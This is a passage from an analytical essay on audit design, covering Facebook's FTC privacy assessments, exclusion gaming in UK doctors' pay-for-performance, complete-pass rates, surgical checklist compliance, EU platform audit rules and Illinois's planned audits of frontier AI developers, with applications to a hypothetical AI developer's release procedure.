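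Facebook replied that the order limited the assessment to Facebook, Inc. and that the company applied its controls to acquired companies where appropriate. PwC confirmed in 2015 that its assessment excluded independently operated affiliates, although it tested Facebook's controls where those affiliates used them. In 2017 Facebook said it had introduced a control specifically for acquisitions, and that PwC had tested both the process and its application. This answers part of the FTC's question, but the exclusion of affiliates can't explain why PwC missed the problems with apps, because the app platform belonged to Facebook itself.

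PwC's reliance on management's statements is a better explanation. PwC gave its first opinion on the programme as Facebook's managers had defined it. If the managers wrote that Facebook enforced its policies but left out that it was more lenient with valuable partners, PwC could compare the records with this incomplete description and find that they matched. The government alleges that Facebook never disclosed the practice to its assessor, which supports PwC. An assessor can't be expected to guess every secret policy, but it can ask for a list of violations and check whether similar cases had similar outcomes.

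The weak design of the controls explains at least as much, and it's harder to excuse. The order required a programme "reasonably designed" to address privacy risks, and the assessor had to explain how the controls met that requirement. A tick-box and a test for a working link were plainly poor protection on a platform with tens of millions of apps. PwC could have seen that without anyone admitting it, by asking what would happen if a developer accepted the rules and ignored them.

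PwC seems to have come to a similar view by its next assessment, which covered 2017 to February 2019. The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy* reports that PwC found Facebook's control for handling privacy incidents "not appropriately designed and implemented". PwC also found fault with how the company authorised developers, trained staff and vetted new products. It could not complete the work, but wrote that it would otherwise have concluded that the controls were not operating with sufficient effectiveness. In SOC 2 terms, PwC lacked evidence, as in a disclaimer, but still indicated the negative conclusion of an adverse opinion.

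PwC's findings probably changed because it looked harder. By 2018 the Cambridge Analytica scandal was public and the FTC had reopened its investigation, and the government alleged that Facebook's enforcement had been inconsistent since 2012. Facebook's controls may instead have deteriorated after February 2017. PwC and Facebook declined to comment to The Hill, and neither has publicly explained the change.

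Sampling probably mattered least, although the redactions make this impossible to confirm. The platform had more than 36 million apps in 2012. If 60 of them kept access to friends' data, a random sample of 60 apps had about a 0.01% chance of including one. A sample large enough to be likely to find one would have been as impractical as it was for Anthropic's six runs. No sample size would have helped with the privacy-policy links, because the tool could work perfectly on every app without protecting any users.

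### The new rules for the assessor

The FTC's July 2019 settlement with Facebook led to a new order, which took effect in April 2020. According to the FTC (2019), the order requires the assessor to rely on its own fact-gathering, sampling and testing, and not primarily on what Facebook's managers assert. It also bars Facebook from misrepresenting anything to the assessor, and allows the FTC to approve or remove the assessor.

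| Subject | 2012 order | 2020 order |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Procedures and standards "generally accepted in the profession" | The assessor's own fact-gathering, sampling and testing |
| Conclusion | Certify that the controls work with sufficient effectiveness | Identify gaps and weaknesses |
| App developers | Reasonable controls for the risks Facebook has identified | Yearly self-certification, ongoing reviews and scans, and testing at least every 12 months |
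| Punishing violations | No specific rule among the quoted terms | Based solely on the violation, the developer's malice or record, and the law |

The FTC's *Preliminary Finding of Facts in Support of the Order to Show Cause* sets out a rule on punishments that makes a vague duty specific enough for an auditor to test. Under the rule, a developer's revenue is no longer a permitted reason for leniency. If two developers with similar records commit the same violation and only the smaller one loses access, the auditor has a possible deviation to investigate.

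The duty to identify gaps is just as important, because it lets an assessor report that most of a programme is sound and still describe the part that isn't. An assessor asked to certify that controls work has to reduce mixed results to a yes or a no, as PwC did.

Facebook also explained in *Final FTC Agreement Represents a New Level of Accountability for Privacy* (2020) that its executives, including the chief executive, would certify compliance to the FTC every quarter and every year. The assessor would report directly to a new privacy committee of independent directors, and so could raise findings without going through managers who might dislike them.

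### Results under the new order

The consulting firm Protiviti carried out the first assessment, which covered six months from 25 October 2020. Protiviti (2021) addressed its summary to Michel Protti, Facebook's chief privacy officer for product, with a copy to the privacy committee. Protti (2021) wrote in *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* that Facebook then submitted the report to the FTC and the Department of Justice.

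The covering letter from Facebook (2021) emphasised that Protiviti had found the programme "appropriately comprehensive" in scope and structure, with the main foundations in place. It also acknowledged gaps and weaknesses, and three general observations: the privacy department needed to become a more independent compliance function, staff across the company had to document risks and controls more rigorously, and more of the work needed automating. Protiviti's own summary, as quoted by MLex, was blunter, saying that the gaps "demonstrate that substantial additional work is required".

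Protiviti's conclusion was therefore worse than PwC's in 2017, even though Facebook had completely rebuilt the programme in the meantime. The difference is more likely to come from changes in what the assessor had to look for and report than from a decline in the privacy controls, so we can learn little about whether Facebook improved by comparing the two conclusions.

Outsiders could check very little of this. According to MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*, the public version of the 230-page report left out the explanation of the gaps, how many documents Protiviti reviewed and how many people it interviewed. A footnote in Facebook's covering letter compares the effort with PwC's assessment of 2015 to 2017, but the comparison is blacked out.

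The FTC had the full text of Protiviti's report, and in May 2023 it accused the company, by then called Meta, of violating the 2020 order. Appel (2023) connects the accusation to the gaps and weaknesses in the report. Meta's *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023) disputed the accusation, saying that the company had been in compliance with every requirement after the first assessment and that a new programme of this size was bound to have room for improvement. This defence is partly reasonable, since a six-month-old programme can have gaps without breaching the order. But Meta quoted only the favourable parts of Protiviti's conclusion, and the public didn't have the full report to compare them with.

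The FTC also accused Meta of breaking an earlier promise about apps. In April 2018 Facebook began cutting off an app's access to a user's non-public information if the user had not used the app for 90 days. On 16 June 2020 an engineer noticed that an app could still fetch data about a person who had stopped using it, through the credentials of a friend who still used it. As with Anthropic's filters, the check was missing from an entire route, and an auditor who tested only direct requests might have found no deviations. Facebook reported the error to the FTC 13 days after the engineer found it.

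In its formal response of April 2024, Meta (2024) claimed that it had addressed all of Protiviti's 2021 findings and that the 2023 assessment affirmed the programme's design. Most of the text supporting those claims is redacted.

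## Not-applicable results and complete passes: evidence from clinical audits

PwC had to reduce Facebook's 61 privacy controls to one conclusion. Readers can learn more from a pass rate, provided the auditor explains what was counted.

Suppose the invented developer revises its release procedure so that some of the 12 steps are due only when a new version is clearly more capable than the last. An auditor draws 60 instances from that year's records. The developer's staff carried out the step in 28, missed it in two, and entered "not applicable" for the other 30.

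| How the auditor treats the 30 markings | Calculation | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them as passes | 58/60 | 96.7% |
| Leaves them out | 28/30 | 93.3% |
| Finds that staff skipped a step that was due in 10 of them, and leaves out the other 20 | 28/40 | 70.0% |

Counting not-applicable markings as passes is wrong even if every marking is correct, because a step that never came due is no evidence that staff would have carried it out. It also makes the result look more certain than it is. Two deviations in 60 tested instances give an upper bound of 10.1% on the deviation rate, but if the step was due in only 30 of the 60, the upper bound is 19.5%. An auditor who wants 60 tested instances has to keep drawing until the sample contains 60 in which the step was due.

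Leaving out the 30 not-applicable markings lowers the pass rate by only three percentage points, but finding that 10 of them are false lowers it by another 23. The auditor therefore has to test the markings as well as the steps, by looking for evidence that the condition had not arisen, such as test results in which the new version did no better than the old one. If 10 of the 30 markings are false, a random check of 10 has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one of them. If all 10 markings checked are true, up to six of the remaining 20 could still be false, at 95% confidence, and the pass rate could be as low as 28 out of 36, or 78%. With only 30 markings, it makes sense to check them all.

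The auditor should decide whether a step was due before checking whether staff carried it out. *The American Society of Breast Surgeons and Quality Payment Programs* describes a US rule that instead lets the result affect which cases count. If a surgeon has a good reason for not meeting a quality measure, the case is excluded, but if the surgeon meets the measure anyway, it counts as a pass. Suppose 64 of 80 ordinary patients (80%) receive a treatment, as do 10 of another 20 for whom the surgeon had a good reason to withhold it. Under this rule the rate is 74 out of 90, or 82%. The rule gives surgeons credit for extra effort, but it can only raise the rate, because the special cases are counted only when they pass.

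Auditors should report separately any steps that were due but that they could not test. Suppose that in five of the 30 instances listed as "not applicable", the step was due but the developer had deleted the logs. Treating these five as deviations, as accountants do, gives a pass rate of 28 out of 35, or 80%. If staff had carried out the step all five times, the rate would be 94%. Listing the five under "not applicable" hides this uncertainty.

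The auditor should also publish the number of not-applicable results for each step, with the reasons. If half the sample dropped out because the new versions were no more capable, a reader who sees only "93.3%" has no reason to ask how the developer established that.

### Patients whom English doctors left out

The best evidence on how people use not-applicable markings comes from family doctors in the UK. In 2004 the National Health Service's Quality and Outcomes Framework tied a quarter of their pay to more than a hundred quality indicators. A typical indicator was the share of patients with high blood pressure whose doctors had brought it under control. Doctors could exclude a patient from the calculation for any of nine permitted reasons without losing money. The scheme called this "exception reporting", but this section calls it "exclusion" because accountants use "exception" to mean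 a deviation.

Some exclusions are plainly correct. *The equity dimension in evaluations of the quality and outcomes framework* gives the example of women who have had a mastectomy, whom doctors leave out of the mammography score. Other exclusions require judgement. Roland argues in *Should doctors be able to exclude patients from pay-for-performance schemes?* that a doctor should not have to control cholesterol rigorously in a diabetic patient who is dying of lung cancer.

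In a national study published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in July 2008, Tim Doran and co-authors compared rates of these exclusions across English practices and indicators, and looked at whether patients' characteristics explained the differences. The median practice initially excluded 5.3% of patients, according to Roland. The official rate for England as a whole was similar, at 5.83%, according to NHS Digital's *The Quality and Outcomes Framework 2006/07 Exception Report*.

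Exclusion rates varied widely around the averages, both between indicators and between practices. In 2008–09 doctors excluded no patients from seven of the indicators, but 24% from the one for giving beta-blockers, a common heart drug, to people with coronary heart disease. The median exclusion rate was 2.7% for indicators that only required a measurement and 10% for those that required a treatment. Most practices excluded few patients, but 1% of practices initially excluded more than 15%.

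Exclusions also widened the gap between what doctors earned and how many patients they treated. Fleetcroft, Steel and colleagues (2008), in *Mind the gap!*, compared the share of the maximum payment that each English practice received with the share of its eligible patients who received the care. On average, the payment share was 13.3 percentage points higher. Exclusions caused about half of this gap, and the rest arose because doctors could earn the full payment without reaching 100% of patients.

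### How far doctors gamed the scheme

Excluding an untreated patient raises the pass rate. A practice that has treated 80 of its 100 patients can go from 80% to 80.8% by excluding one of the other 20. An earlier study by Doran's group, quoted in Healthcare Economist's *Pay for Performance Programs in the United Kingdom* (2009), found that the exclusion rate was the strongest predictor of reported achievement in the scheme's first year. A 1% increase in exclusions was associated with a 0.31% increase in achievement, and a few practices appeared to have reached high scores by excluding many patients.

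This correlation is weak evidence of gaming, because legitimate exclusions also raise the rate. For example, a patient who is allergic to a drug will not have received it, so correctly excluding that patient raises the rate.

*Doctor Behaviour Under a Pay for Performance Contract* (Gravelle, Sutton and Ma, 2007) uses the payment rules as a better test. Each indicator had an upper threshold, for example 70% of patients, above which a higher rate earned nothing more. Only practices below the threshold therefore had a financial reason to exclude more patients, and the payment per point rose by 75% in the second year. Among 916 Scottish practices, those below a threshold in the first year excluded more patients in the second year than those above it.

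From this difference, Gravelle and colleagues estimated that the practices below the thresholds might have wrongly excluded 0.87% of patients, or 10.9% of the patients they excluded. The estimate assumes that the difference was due to money. Practices that missed a target may also have had patients who were harder to treat, or may have learned after a bad year to record exclusions they were already entitled to.

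Even if the estimate is right, the effect on a typical score was small. A practice that excludes 8% of its patients and reports 80% success among the rest would score 79.2% if the wrongly excluded 0.87% were counted as failures. About nine in ten practices were also above the upper thresholds and could have treated 12.4% fewer patients, on average, without losing income.

*Exception Reporting Improves Pay-for-Performance Benefits* (Contemporary Pediatrics, 2008) reported that the 2008 study likewise found that gaming was rare and that the scheme benefited from exclusions. Age, sex and socio-economic position explained only 2.7% of the variation in exclusion rates. This suggests that doctors were not systematically excluding poorer patients, but nearly all the variation remains unexplained, and gaming could account for some of it.

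Later work shows that exclusions increased when targets became harder to reach. Roland writes that when one local scheme paid doctors extra for meeting higher targets, they met them largely by excluding more patients. After the national target for flu vaccination rose, exclusions increased by 0.26% overall and by 0.5% among the practices that started furthest from the target. He still concludes that gaming does not appear to be on a large scale. Roland is not a neutral judge, because he advised on the negotiations that created the national scheme and its exclusions, but the Scottish estimate supports his conclusion.

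Practices can also game their results by leaving patients off the disease register. Gravelle and colleagues found that practices below a threshold in the first year reported fewer patients with the relevant disease in the second. A patient left off the register does not count as an exclusion, so checking the exclusions would not reveal the omission. An AI developer could do the same by describing a new model as a minor update and leaving it off the list of releases.

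These statistical methods are of little use for auditing AI developers. Researchers could detect a shift of less than 1% of patients because they had data from hundreds of practices with the same indicators and known payment thresholds. There are only about a dozen frontier developers, each with its own procedures, so an auditor has to read the markings and the evidence for them instead.

In the UK scheme, local health bodies called primary care trusts had to check the payments. Stirling, a journalist at the doctors' magazine *Pulse*, reports that the Audit Commission, which then audited public spending in England, found exclusion rates ranging from 2.5% to 15.1% of patients within a single trust. Some trusts could not be confident that their payments were justified. But HFMA's *Commission* reports that trusts had a clear idea of whether payments were correct if they checked the claims and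 sent a suitably trained doctor to examine the evidence each year. A similar check at an AI developer would need someone who can tell whether a capability test supports the claim that a model fell below a threshold.

### Which reasons justify leaving a case out

Without exclusions, doctors would have had to choose between losing money and giving treatment that did not suit the patient. Roland notes that some doctors on similar schemes in the United States reportedly removed uncooperative patients from their lists. Similarly, if a developer's staff lose marks for omitting steps that were not due, they may run pointless tests or sign meaningless forms to keep the score up.

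But a reason that justifies not penalising a doctor may not justify calling a step "not applicable". *Exempting dissenting patients from pay for performance schemes*, by Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues, examined the reasons 8,229 English practices recorded for exempting patients in 2008–09. The table combines its figures, as Roland gives them, with invented equivalents at an AI developer.

| Doctor's reason | Share of exclusions | Equivalent at a developer | How to count the equivalent |
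|---|---|---|---|
| The patient had only recently registered or received the diagnosis | Nearly all of 40.6% | A review is due 30 days after release, and the model came out last week | Not applicable yet |
| The patient declined | 30.1% | An outside expert declined to test the model | Deviation, unless the procedure made the test optional in that case |
| The doctor judged the care unsuitable | 26.3% | A manager judged a test irrelevant to the model | Not applicable only if the procedure's written condition was absent |
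| The service was unavailable | Under 0.01% | The only specialist who could sign was travelling | Deviation |

Patients have a right to refuse treatment, so it would be unfair to blame the doctor when they do. A developer has no comparable excuse when an outside expert is busy, because it can hire another or delay the release. Doctors almost never cited unavailability, but it is the reason the invented developer would be most tempted to give. If its staff had marked the 12 missing biosecurity sign-offs "not applicable: specialist away", the pass rate for that step would have risen from 76% to 100%.

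Doctors were more likely to exclude the sickest patients. Roland cites a study in which the odds that a doctor excluded a patient on clinical grounds were 68.7 times as high for people with four or more conditions as for people with one. Excluding them may be good practice, since researchers developed treatment guidelines mostly on patients with a single disease. But the remaining patients were healthier than average, so the pass rate described easier cases.

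For a developer, not-applicable results would be more suspicious if they clustered among the most capable models. More capable models usually require extra safety steps, so most of the true not-applicable results should involve weaker models. A doctor excludes one patient at a time, but a developer that judges a model to be below a capability threshold may mark several steps "not applicable" for that model and all its later updates. An auditor who checks 30 such markings may be checking one judgement 30 times, and would do better to examine the judgement itself.

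Researchers often avoid relying on the doctors' exclusions. *Effect of social deprivation on blood pressure monitoring and control in England* kept every patient on the disease register in the denominator. *Does the quality and outcomes framework reduce psychiatric admissions* sorted patients into three groups instead of calculating one rate. Accounting for exclusions can change a comparison between practices. When some practices left the payment scheme, their scores on 16 indicators fell behind those of the practices that stayed, but *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)* found that the gap shrank after adjusting for exclusions, because the remaining practices had excluded more patients. The data did not show whether those exclusions were justified, so an auditor needs the reasons for exclusions as well as the counts.

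### Counting only complete passes

Thomas Nolan and Donald Berwick, two specialists in health care improvement, argued in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2006 that hospitals should count a patient's care as a success only if the patient received everything that was due. They called this all-or-none measurement. The equivalent for an AI developer is the complete-pass rate, the share of releases in which every applicable step passed.

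If a procedure has 12 steps, each step passes 95% of the time, and the steps are independent, the complete-pass rate is 0.95^12, or 54%, so nearly half the releases would miss at least one step. For 95% of releases to be complete, each step would have to pass 99.6% of the time.

Steps in a real procedure are rarely independent, because the same rushed team may skip several at once. If each step in a 12-step procedure passes 95% of the time, the complete-pass rate can be anywhere from 40%, when no two failures fall in the same release, to 95%, when the failures always coincide. The auditor therefore can't calculate the complete-pass rate from the pass rates of individual steps and has to count complete passes release by release.

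In its first year, the invented developer had an ordinary pass rate of 98% but a complete-pass rate of 76%, because its 12 failures were in 12 different releases. If all 12 had been in one release, both rates would have been 98%. Compared with the ordinary rate, the complete-pass rate is a better measure of how many releases had a gap but a worse measure of how large the gaps were. Publishing the number of releases with no missed steps, one missed step and several missed steps would show both.

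False not-applicable results inflate the complete-pass rate more than the ordinary rate. Marking the 12 missing sign-offs "not applicable" would raise the complete-pass rate from 76% to 100%, but the ordinary rate by only two points. If the auditor could not test one of a release's 12 steps, the release cannot count as complete, though it may still count as incomplete if another step failed.

### Objections to the complete-pass rate

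One objection is that a trivial step counts as much as a vital one. Suppose another developer never misses a biosecurity sign-off but files its release notes late for 10 of 50 releases. Its complete-pass rate is 80%, only slightly above the invented developer's 76%, although its failures are harmless. The obvious answer is to include only steps whose absence would make a release unacceptable. The developer and auditor should agree on that list before testing, so that the developer can't call a step trivial after failing it.

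The complete-pass rate can also be unstable. With 50 releases and independent steps that each pass 95% of the time, it has a standard error of seven percentage points, compared with 0.9 points for the ordinary rate. But it responds more strongly to real changes. If every step improves from 95% to 97%, the ordinary rate rises by two points and the complete-pass rate by 15. Each increase is about 2.2 times its standard error, so in this example the complete-pass rate is almost as good as the ordinary rate at detecting the improvement.

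The objection is stronger when performance is poor. With 12 independent steps, a developer that carries out each step 60% of the time has a complete-pass rate of 0.2%, and one that does so 70% of the time has a rate of 1.4%. Over 50 releases each, there is a 45% chance that both would score zero, although the second developer is clearly better. Weng, Hess and Lipner (2011), who compared the two kinds of score for doctors treating diabetes, point out that a weighted average gives partial credit, so researchers can identify the worst performers.

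Comparisons between companies can also be unfair, because a longer procedure gives staff more chances to fail. If staff pass each step 95% of the time and the steps are independent, a developer with six steps would have 74% complete passes and one with 12 would have 54%, so the more cautious company would look worse. A developer's own complete-pass rate may also fall in a year when it releases more capable models, simply because more steps become due. The rate is therefore best for following one procedure over time, with releases grouped by how many steps applied.

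Nolan and Berwick replied to their critics in the same journal, also under the title *All-or-None Measurement of Health Care Quality* (2006). They wrote that "trying harder is not the answer" and that their main concern was the reliability of the system around doctors and nurses. In their view, combining good measures makes faults in that system easier to see and places more of the responsibility on the organisation. This is a good reason to use the all-or-none rate inside a company, where managers can look for the step that failed, but a weaker reason to publish the rate alone, because an outsider who reads "76%" cannot tell that every failure was in the biosecurity sign-off.

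A study of children's operations shows how the two kinds of rate differ. Observers watched staff use a checklist before 484 operations and noted whether they said each of its six items aloud, including the patient's identity, weight and allergies. *Adherence to the Pediatric Preinduction Checklist Is Improved When Parents Are Engaged* reports that staff completed the whole list in 41% of cases and part of it in 55%. If the items had been independent and equally reliable, a pass rate of 86% on each would have produced a complete-pass rate of 41%. A hospital that counted partly completed lists as "used" could have reported that the checklist was used in 96% of cases.

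### Recorded and observed completion

All these calculations assume the records are accurate. Surgical checklists allow an unusually direct test of this, because researchers can watch an operation and compare what the team did with what it recorded. The World Health Organization's checklist has three phases: a sign-in before the anaesthetic, a time-out before the first cut and a sign-out before the patient leaves the room.

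Levy, Senter and Hawkins (2012), in *Implementing a surgical checklist*, found that staff at a specialist children's hospital carried out only about four of the 13 checklist items in most operations. Levy and colleagues blamed how the hospital had introduced the checklist. Their study covers one hospital, so it can't show how common the problem is. Staff may also have behaved differently because they were being watched, probably by taking more care, in which case they usually completed even fewer items.

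Researchers later compared medical records with video of 45 operations recorded between August and October 2021. Surgical Safety Technologies, which sells the recording system, reports that teams went through the sign-in and time-out in every operation and the sign-out in 80%. But the quality of completion was 47% on video and 89% in the medical records. The sample is small and the company benefits from showing that records are unreliable, so the exact gap deserves little weight. Salgado, Barber and Danic argue that fully judging whether surgical checklists work requires knowing how faithfully teams carry them out, and that direct observation is the most effective way to find out.

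Observation also produces errors. In *Methodology and bias in assessing compliance with a surgical safety checklist*, medical students and nurses both observed time-outs, and their results differed significantly on 10 of the 11 items. Salgado and colleagues instead made audio recordings and scored them with a standard system. Recordings allow two people to score the same operation separately and discuss any disagreement.

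Poor completion may be due to faults in the procedure as much as to the staff. ECRI (2014), a patient safety organisation, describes a children's hospital that raised adherence to its checklist from 30% to 96% of operations in two years. The hospital had expected surgeons to lead the checklist but had never specified their role. It clarified definitions and expectations, standardised the process, and let staff adapt the list to the hospital's needs. But better completion does not guarantee better results for patients. Roybal, Tsao and colleagues, in *Surgical Safety Checklists in Children's Surgery*, cite a Michigan checklist programme that reduced neither surgical complications nor deaths within 30 days.

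An AI developer's sign-offs have the same weakness as a surgical checklist, but the size of the gap in hospitals can't be used to estimate its size at a developer. Surgical teams work through a spoken list several times a day with a patient waiting, whereas a release team completes its steps about once a week and may have days to do so. The release team may also have stronger commercial reasons to hurry.

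Some of a developer's records are easier to verify than a surgical checklist. When a surgeon reads out a patient's allergies, the tick is the only trace, but when an engineer tests a filter by sending requests to a model, the systems that run the model can log them. For the biosecurity sign-off, an auditor could check whether the test requests had reached the exact version about to go live by the time the specialist signed. If the signed form records that she tested the filters on 3 March but the logs contain no test requests before the release, the instance is a deviation. Steps that consist of reading and judgement leave fewer traces, so the auditor could sit in on a few of those reviews at short notice and compare what the reviewers do with what they later record.

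## Audits required by law or agreement: EU platform audits and the 2026 rules for AI developers

An auditor can sit in on a developer's safety reviews at short notice only if the developer agrees or a law obliges it to. In the European Union, Article 37 of the Digital Services Act already requires very large online platforms and search engines to commission an independent audit at least once a year. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out how auditors must work and what they must report.

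The platform chooses the auditor but may not influence the methods or the conclusions. It must give the auditor access to its data, computer systems, testing environments, premises and staff. The duty extends to relevant subcontractors, which would have mattered in Anthropic's case, where outside vendors vetted the contractors. Before work starts, the two sides sign an agreement that lists every obligation under audit. The auditor attaches it to the report, so readers can tell if an obligation is missing. Each audit period must begin where the last one ended, so that no months go unexamined.

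These rules cover an AI service if the Commission designates it as a very large platform or search engine, or if a designated platform runs it as part of its service. The regulation's preamble lists chat functions and recommender systems based on large language models as examples of what an auditor may have to assess.

### How the EU rules combine results

For each obligation, the auditor reaches one of three conclusions. "Positive" means the platform complied. "Positive with comments" also means it complied, but the auditor recommends improvements or has remarks about the benchmarks the platform uses to measure its own compliance. "Negative" means it did not comply. Every conclusion requires reasonable assurance, which the regulation defines as high but not absolute.

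The overall opinion follows from these conclusions by a fixed rule. Suppose a platform has 80 obligations:

| Conclusions on the 80 obligations | Overall opinion |
|---|---|
| 80 positive | Positive |
| 79 positive, 1 positive with comments | Positive with comments |
| 79 positive, 1 negative | Negative |
| 1 positive, 79 negative | Negative |
| 79 positive, 1 that the auditor could not assess | None of the three fits, and the auditor must explain why |

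Seventy-nine sound obligations therefore can't outweigh a failed one. The mock rubric by Homewood and colleagues had no such rule.

A negative overall opinion doesn't distinguish one failure from 79, and the EU rules have no equivalent of an accountant's qualified opinion. A long list of obligations can also make a negative opinion very likely. If a platform has a 95% chance of complying with each of 80 obligations, independently of the others, its chance of a positive overall opinion is 0.95^80, or 1.7%. At 99% per obligation, the chance is 45%. The overall opinion is all-or-none, like the complete-pass rate, so anyone comparing two platforms with negative opinions has to count the conclusions on individual obligations.

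The auditor also gives a separate opinion on each voluntary code of conduct the platform has signed, so breaking a voluntary commitment does not make the opinion on its legal duties negative. If the platform broke an obligation for only part of the year, the auditor must document that in the report.

### Failures inside a single obligation

Averaging can still hide a failure within one obligation. The auditor sets a materiality threshold, the point beyond which deviations would reasonably affect the conclusion. Suppose an obligation required the invented developer to follow its 12-step release procedure. The developer's overall deviation rate of 2% would lead to a positive conclusion under a threshold of 5% for all steps combined, but a threshold of 5% for each step would lead to a negative one, because the biosecurity sign-off was missing from 24% of releases. The regulation requires the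 auditor to state the threshold in the report, in words or numbers, but doesn't specify its level or the unit it applies to.

The platform also strongly influences the standard it has to meet, because the auditor's criteria start from the platform's own benchmarks. If a platform meets a benchmark that the auditor considers worth criticising, the preamble directs the auditor to conclude "positive with comments". PwC similarly judged Facebook's privacy programme as the company's managers had defined it. The EU version is better because the auditor's criticism at least appears in the report, but a platform with low benchmarks could receive comments every year and never a negative conclusion on that ground.

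For the duty to reduce risks, the auditor must also assess whether the platform's measures are reasonable, proportionate and effective. A tick-box for app developers, like Facebook's, should fail that test even if it operated as designed every time.

### What EU auditors must disclose about their samples

Under Article 12, the auditor chooses the sample size and method without interference from the platform, and must justify both in the report. The sample must represent the whole audit period. Where relevant, the auditor must also consider changes to the service, differences in how algorithms treat users, and concerns about groups such as children. The report's annexes include the documentation and results of any tests.

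The regulation sets no minimum sample size or confidence level. An auditor could test 25 instances of a control and defend that number as customary, even if it is too small to support the conclusion. Auditors must justify their sample size, but this helps only if someone competent reads the justification and objects when it is inadequate.

The preamble also lets auditors of personalised services either sample from the different groups of users that personalisation creates, or identify the margin of error and explain why it is acceptable. The first option, a stratified sample, is better wherever auditors can identify the groups, because an overall margin of error can hide a failure in one small group.

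### Obligations that did not apply or that nobody could assess

Article 8 defines three conclusions, none of which covers an obligation that never came due. For example, a platform must take special measures in a crisis after the Commission adopts a decision requiring them, but in some years the Commission adopts no such decision. A "positive" conclusion for such a year would repeat the mistake of counting not-applicable markings as passes. The auditor can avoid misleading readers by stating that the Commission made no such decision.

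The regulation deals better with safety measures that a platform considers irrelevant. The Digital Services Act lists 11 kinds of measure for reducing risks. The auditor must examine how the platform decided which of them applied to its service and whether that decision was appropriate, including for measures it did not use. An auditor of an AI developer needs the same power to review decisions by staff to mark steps "not applicable".

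If the auditor can't reach reasonable assurance about an obligation, the report must explain the circumstances and the reasons. The rule for the overall opinion has a gap here, because it allows "positive with comments" when at least one conclusion is of that kind and none is negative. Suppose the conclusions are positive for 78 obligations and positive with comments for one, and the auditor could not assess the last. These results meet the literal conditions for an overall "positive with comments", but without that one comment the platform would have received no overall opinion. A careful auditor would refuse to give that opinion, because it also requires reasonable assurance about all the obligations, but a platform that had withheld evidence could cite the wording in its favour. A future law for AI developers should rule out any positive opinion if the auditor could not assess an obligation.

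### The Illinois audit from 2028

Three American states, California, New York and Illinois, have laws on frontier AI developers, but only Illinois requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which went through the legislature as SB 315, puts its audit duty on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. From 1 January 2028 each of them must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, comply with it, and hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. The rules for that audit are much shorter than the EU's:

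| Subject | EU platform audits | Illinois audits |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Starts where the previous audit ended | Not specified |
| Access | Data, systems, testing environments, staff and premises | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit |
| Sampling | The auditor justifies the size and method | Not mentioned, though the report must describe the methodology |
| Conclusion | One for each obligation, then an overall opinion | Whether the developer "substantially complied", with any material deviations |
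| Steps that were not due | The auditor checks the platform's reasons for some measures | Not mentioned |

The lack of a required audit period is a serious gap. A developer and its auditor could agree to examine a single month, and staff who knew which month could be more careful during it. A first audit that begins in January 2028 would also have almost nothing to sample, because the duty to comply with the framework begins on the same day as the duty to hire an auditor.

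*Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the audit "relatively modest" because it checks whether the developer followed its own framework and does not evaluate the model or the adequacy of its safeguards. The center sees this as a strength of the law, since experts still disagree about safety benchmarks. But it wants developers to publish concrete frameworks, without which an auditor would have little to test.

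The audit covers somewhat more than the framework. Under the same section of the act, a developer must publish a transparency report with every new or substantially modified model and, by default, send the state a summary of the risks of its internal AI use every three months. At the rate of one major release every 110 days that Gomez and colleagues estimate, a developer would publish about three transparency reports a year. It would also send four summaries, so an auditor can check all of these documents. Auditors need sampling for the steps in the framework that staff repeat many times, such as reviews of who can access a model's weights.

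The duty to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours is in a different section, so on a plain reading the audit does not cover it. A later clause creates some doubt, because it lets developers comply through an equivalent federal law and describes the audits under that law as covering incident reporting.

A transparency report is due only if the new version is "substantially modified", and the developer's own framework explains how it decides that. If the hypothetical developer classed 47 of its 50 releases and updates as minor, it would have a perfect record after publishing only three reports. The act does not require or prevent an examination of the other 47 decisions, but the auditor would need one to know whether the record was deserved.

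### What "substantially complied" would mean for the invented developer

The act defines neither "substantially" nor "material". One auditor could find that the invented developer substantially complied, because staff carried out 98% of the steps that were due. Another could find that it did not, because nobody signed off on the biological-weapons filters for 12 of 50 releases. If the missing sign-offs were a material deviation, the first auditor would still have to describe them, the reason for them, and any recommendations for improvement. Readers of the full report might therefore learn about the failure under either finding, but only if the auditor tested the sign-off separately or happened to include one of the 12 releases in the sample.

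The act requires the auditor to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but does not name a standard-setter. Auditors from accounting firms may take this to include their own sampling standards, while auditors who come from AI model testing may read it differently. The state could prevent much of this confusion by issuing, before the first audits, a short list of the standards it means.

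For security, the developer may also require the auditor to read documents only on its premises and may limit copying and note-taking. Some of these restrictions are reasonable for a company that holds dangerous biological test results. But the auditor also needs a fixed copy of the logs before drawing a sample. The restrictions allow for this if the copy stays on the premises in storage that the developer's staff cannot alter.

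The developer hires and pays the auditor. Payment cannot depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other, but the auditor still wants to be hired again next year. It's also unclear whether a consulting contract would count as a financial interest. The EU regulation is stricter and warns platforms against auditors who also sell them other services, such as one-off tests of a content moderation system. If Illinois took the same approach, a firm that had tested a developer's filters could not audit that developer. Few firms understand frontier models, so this would exclude some of the most capable. Under the EU rules, several firms can share an audit if each is independent and together they have the necessary expertise, much as Homewood and colleagues suggest.

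Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a copy of the report itself. It may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law, and it must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency also receive the redacted copy. Unlike the FTC in Facebook's case, the state has no guaranteed access to the full text. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as a frontier model is in use, plus five years, so an investigator could seek it later.

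The developer writes the summary, whereas *Frontier AI Auditing* would have the auditor confirm that a public summary is fair. The act partly makes up for this by prohibiting materially false or misleading statements about compliance. A developer that reported "98% compliance" in its summary and left out the biosecurity sign-off would arguably break that rule, unless it could show it acted reasonably and in good faith.

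### California's rules for auditors

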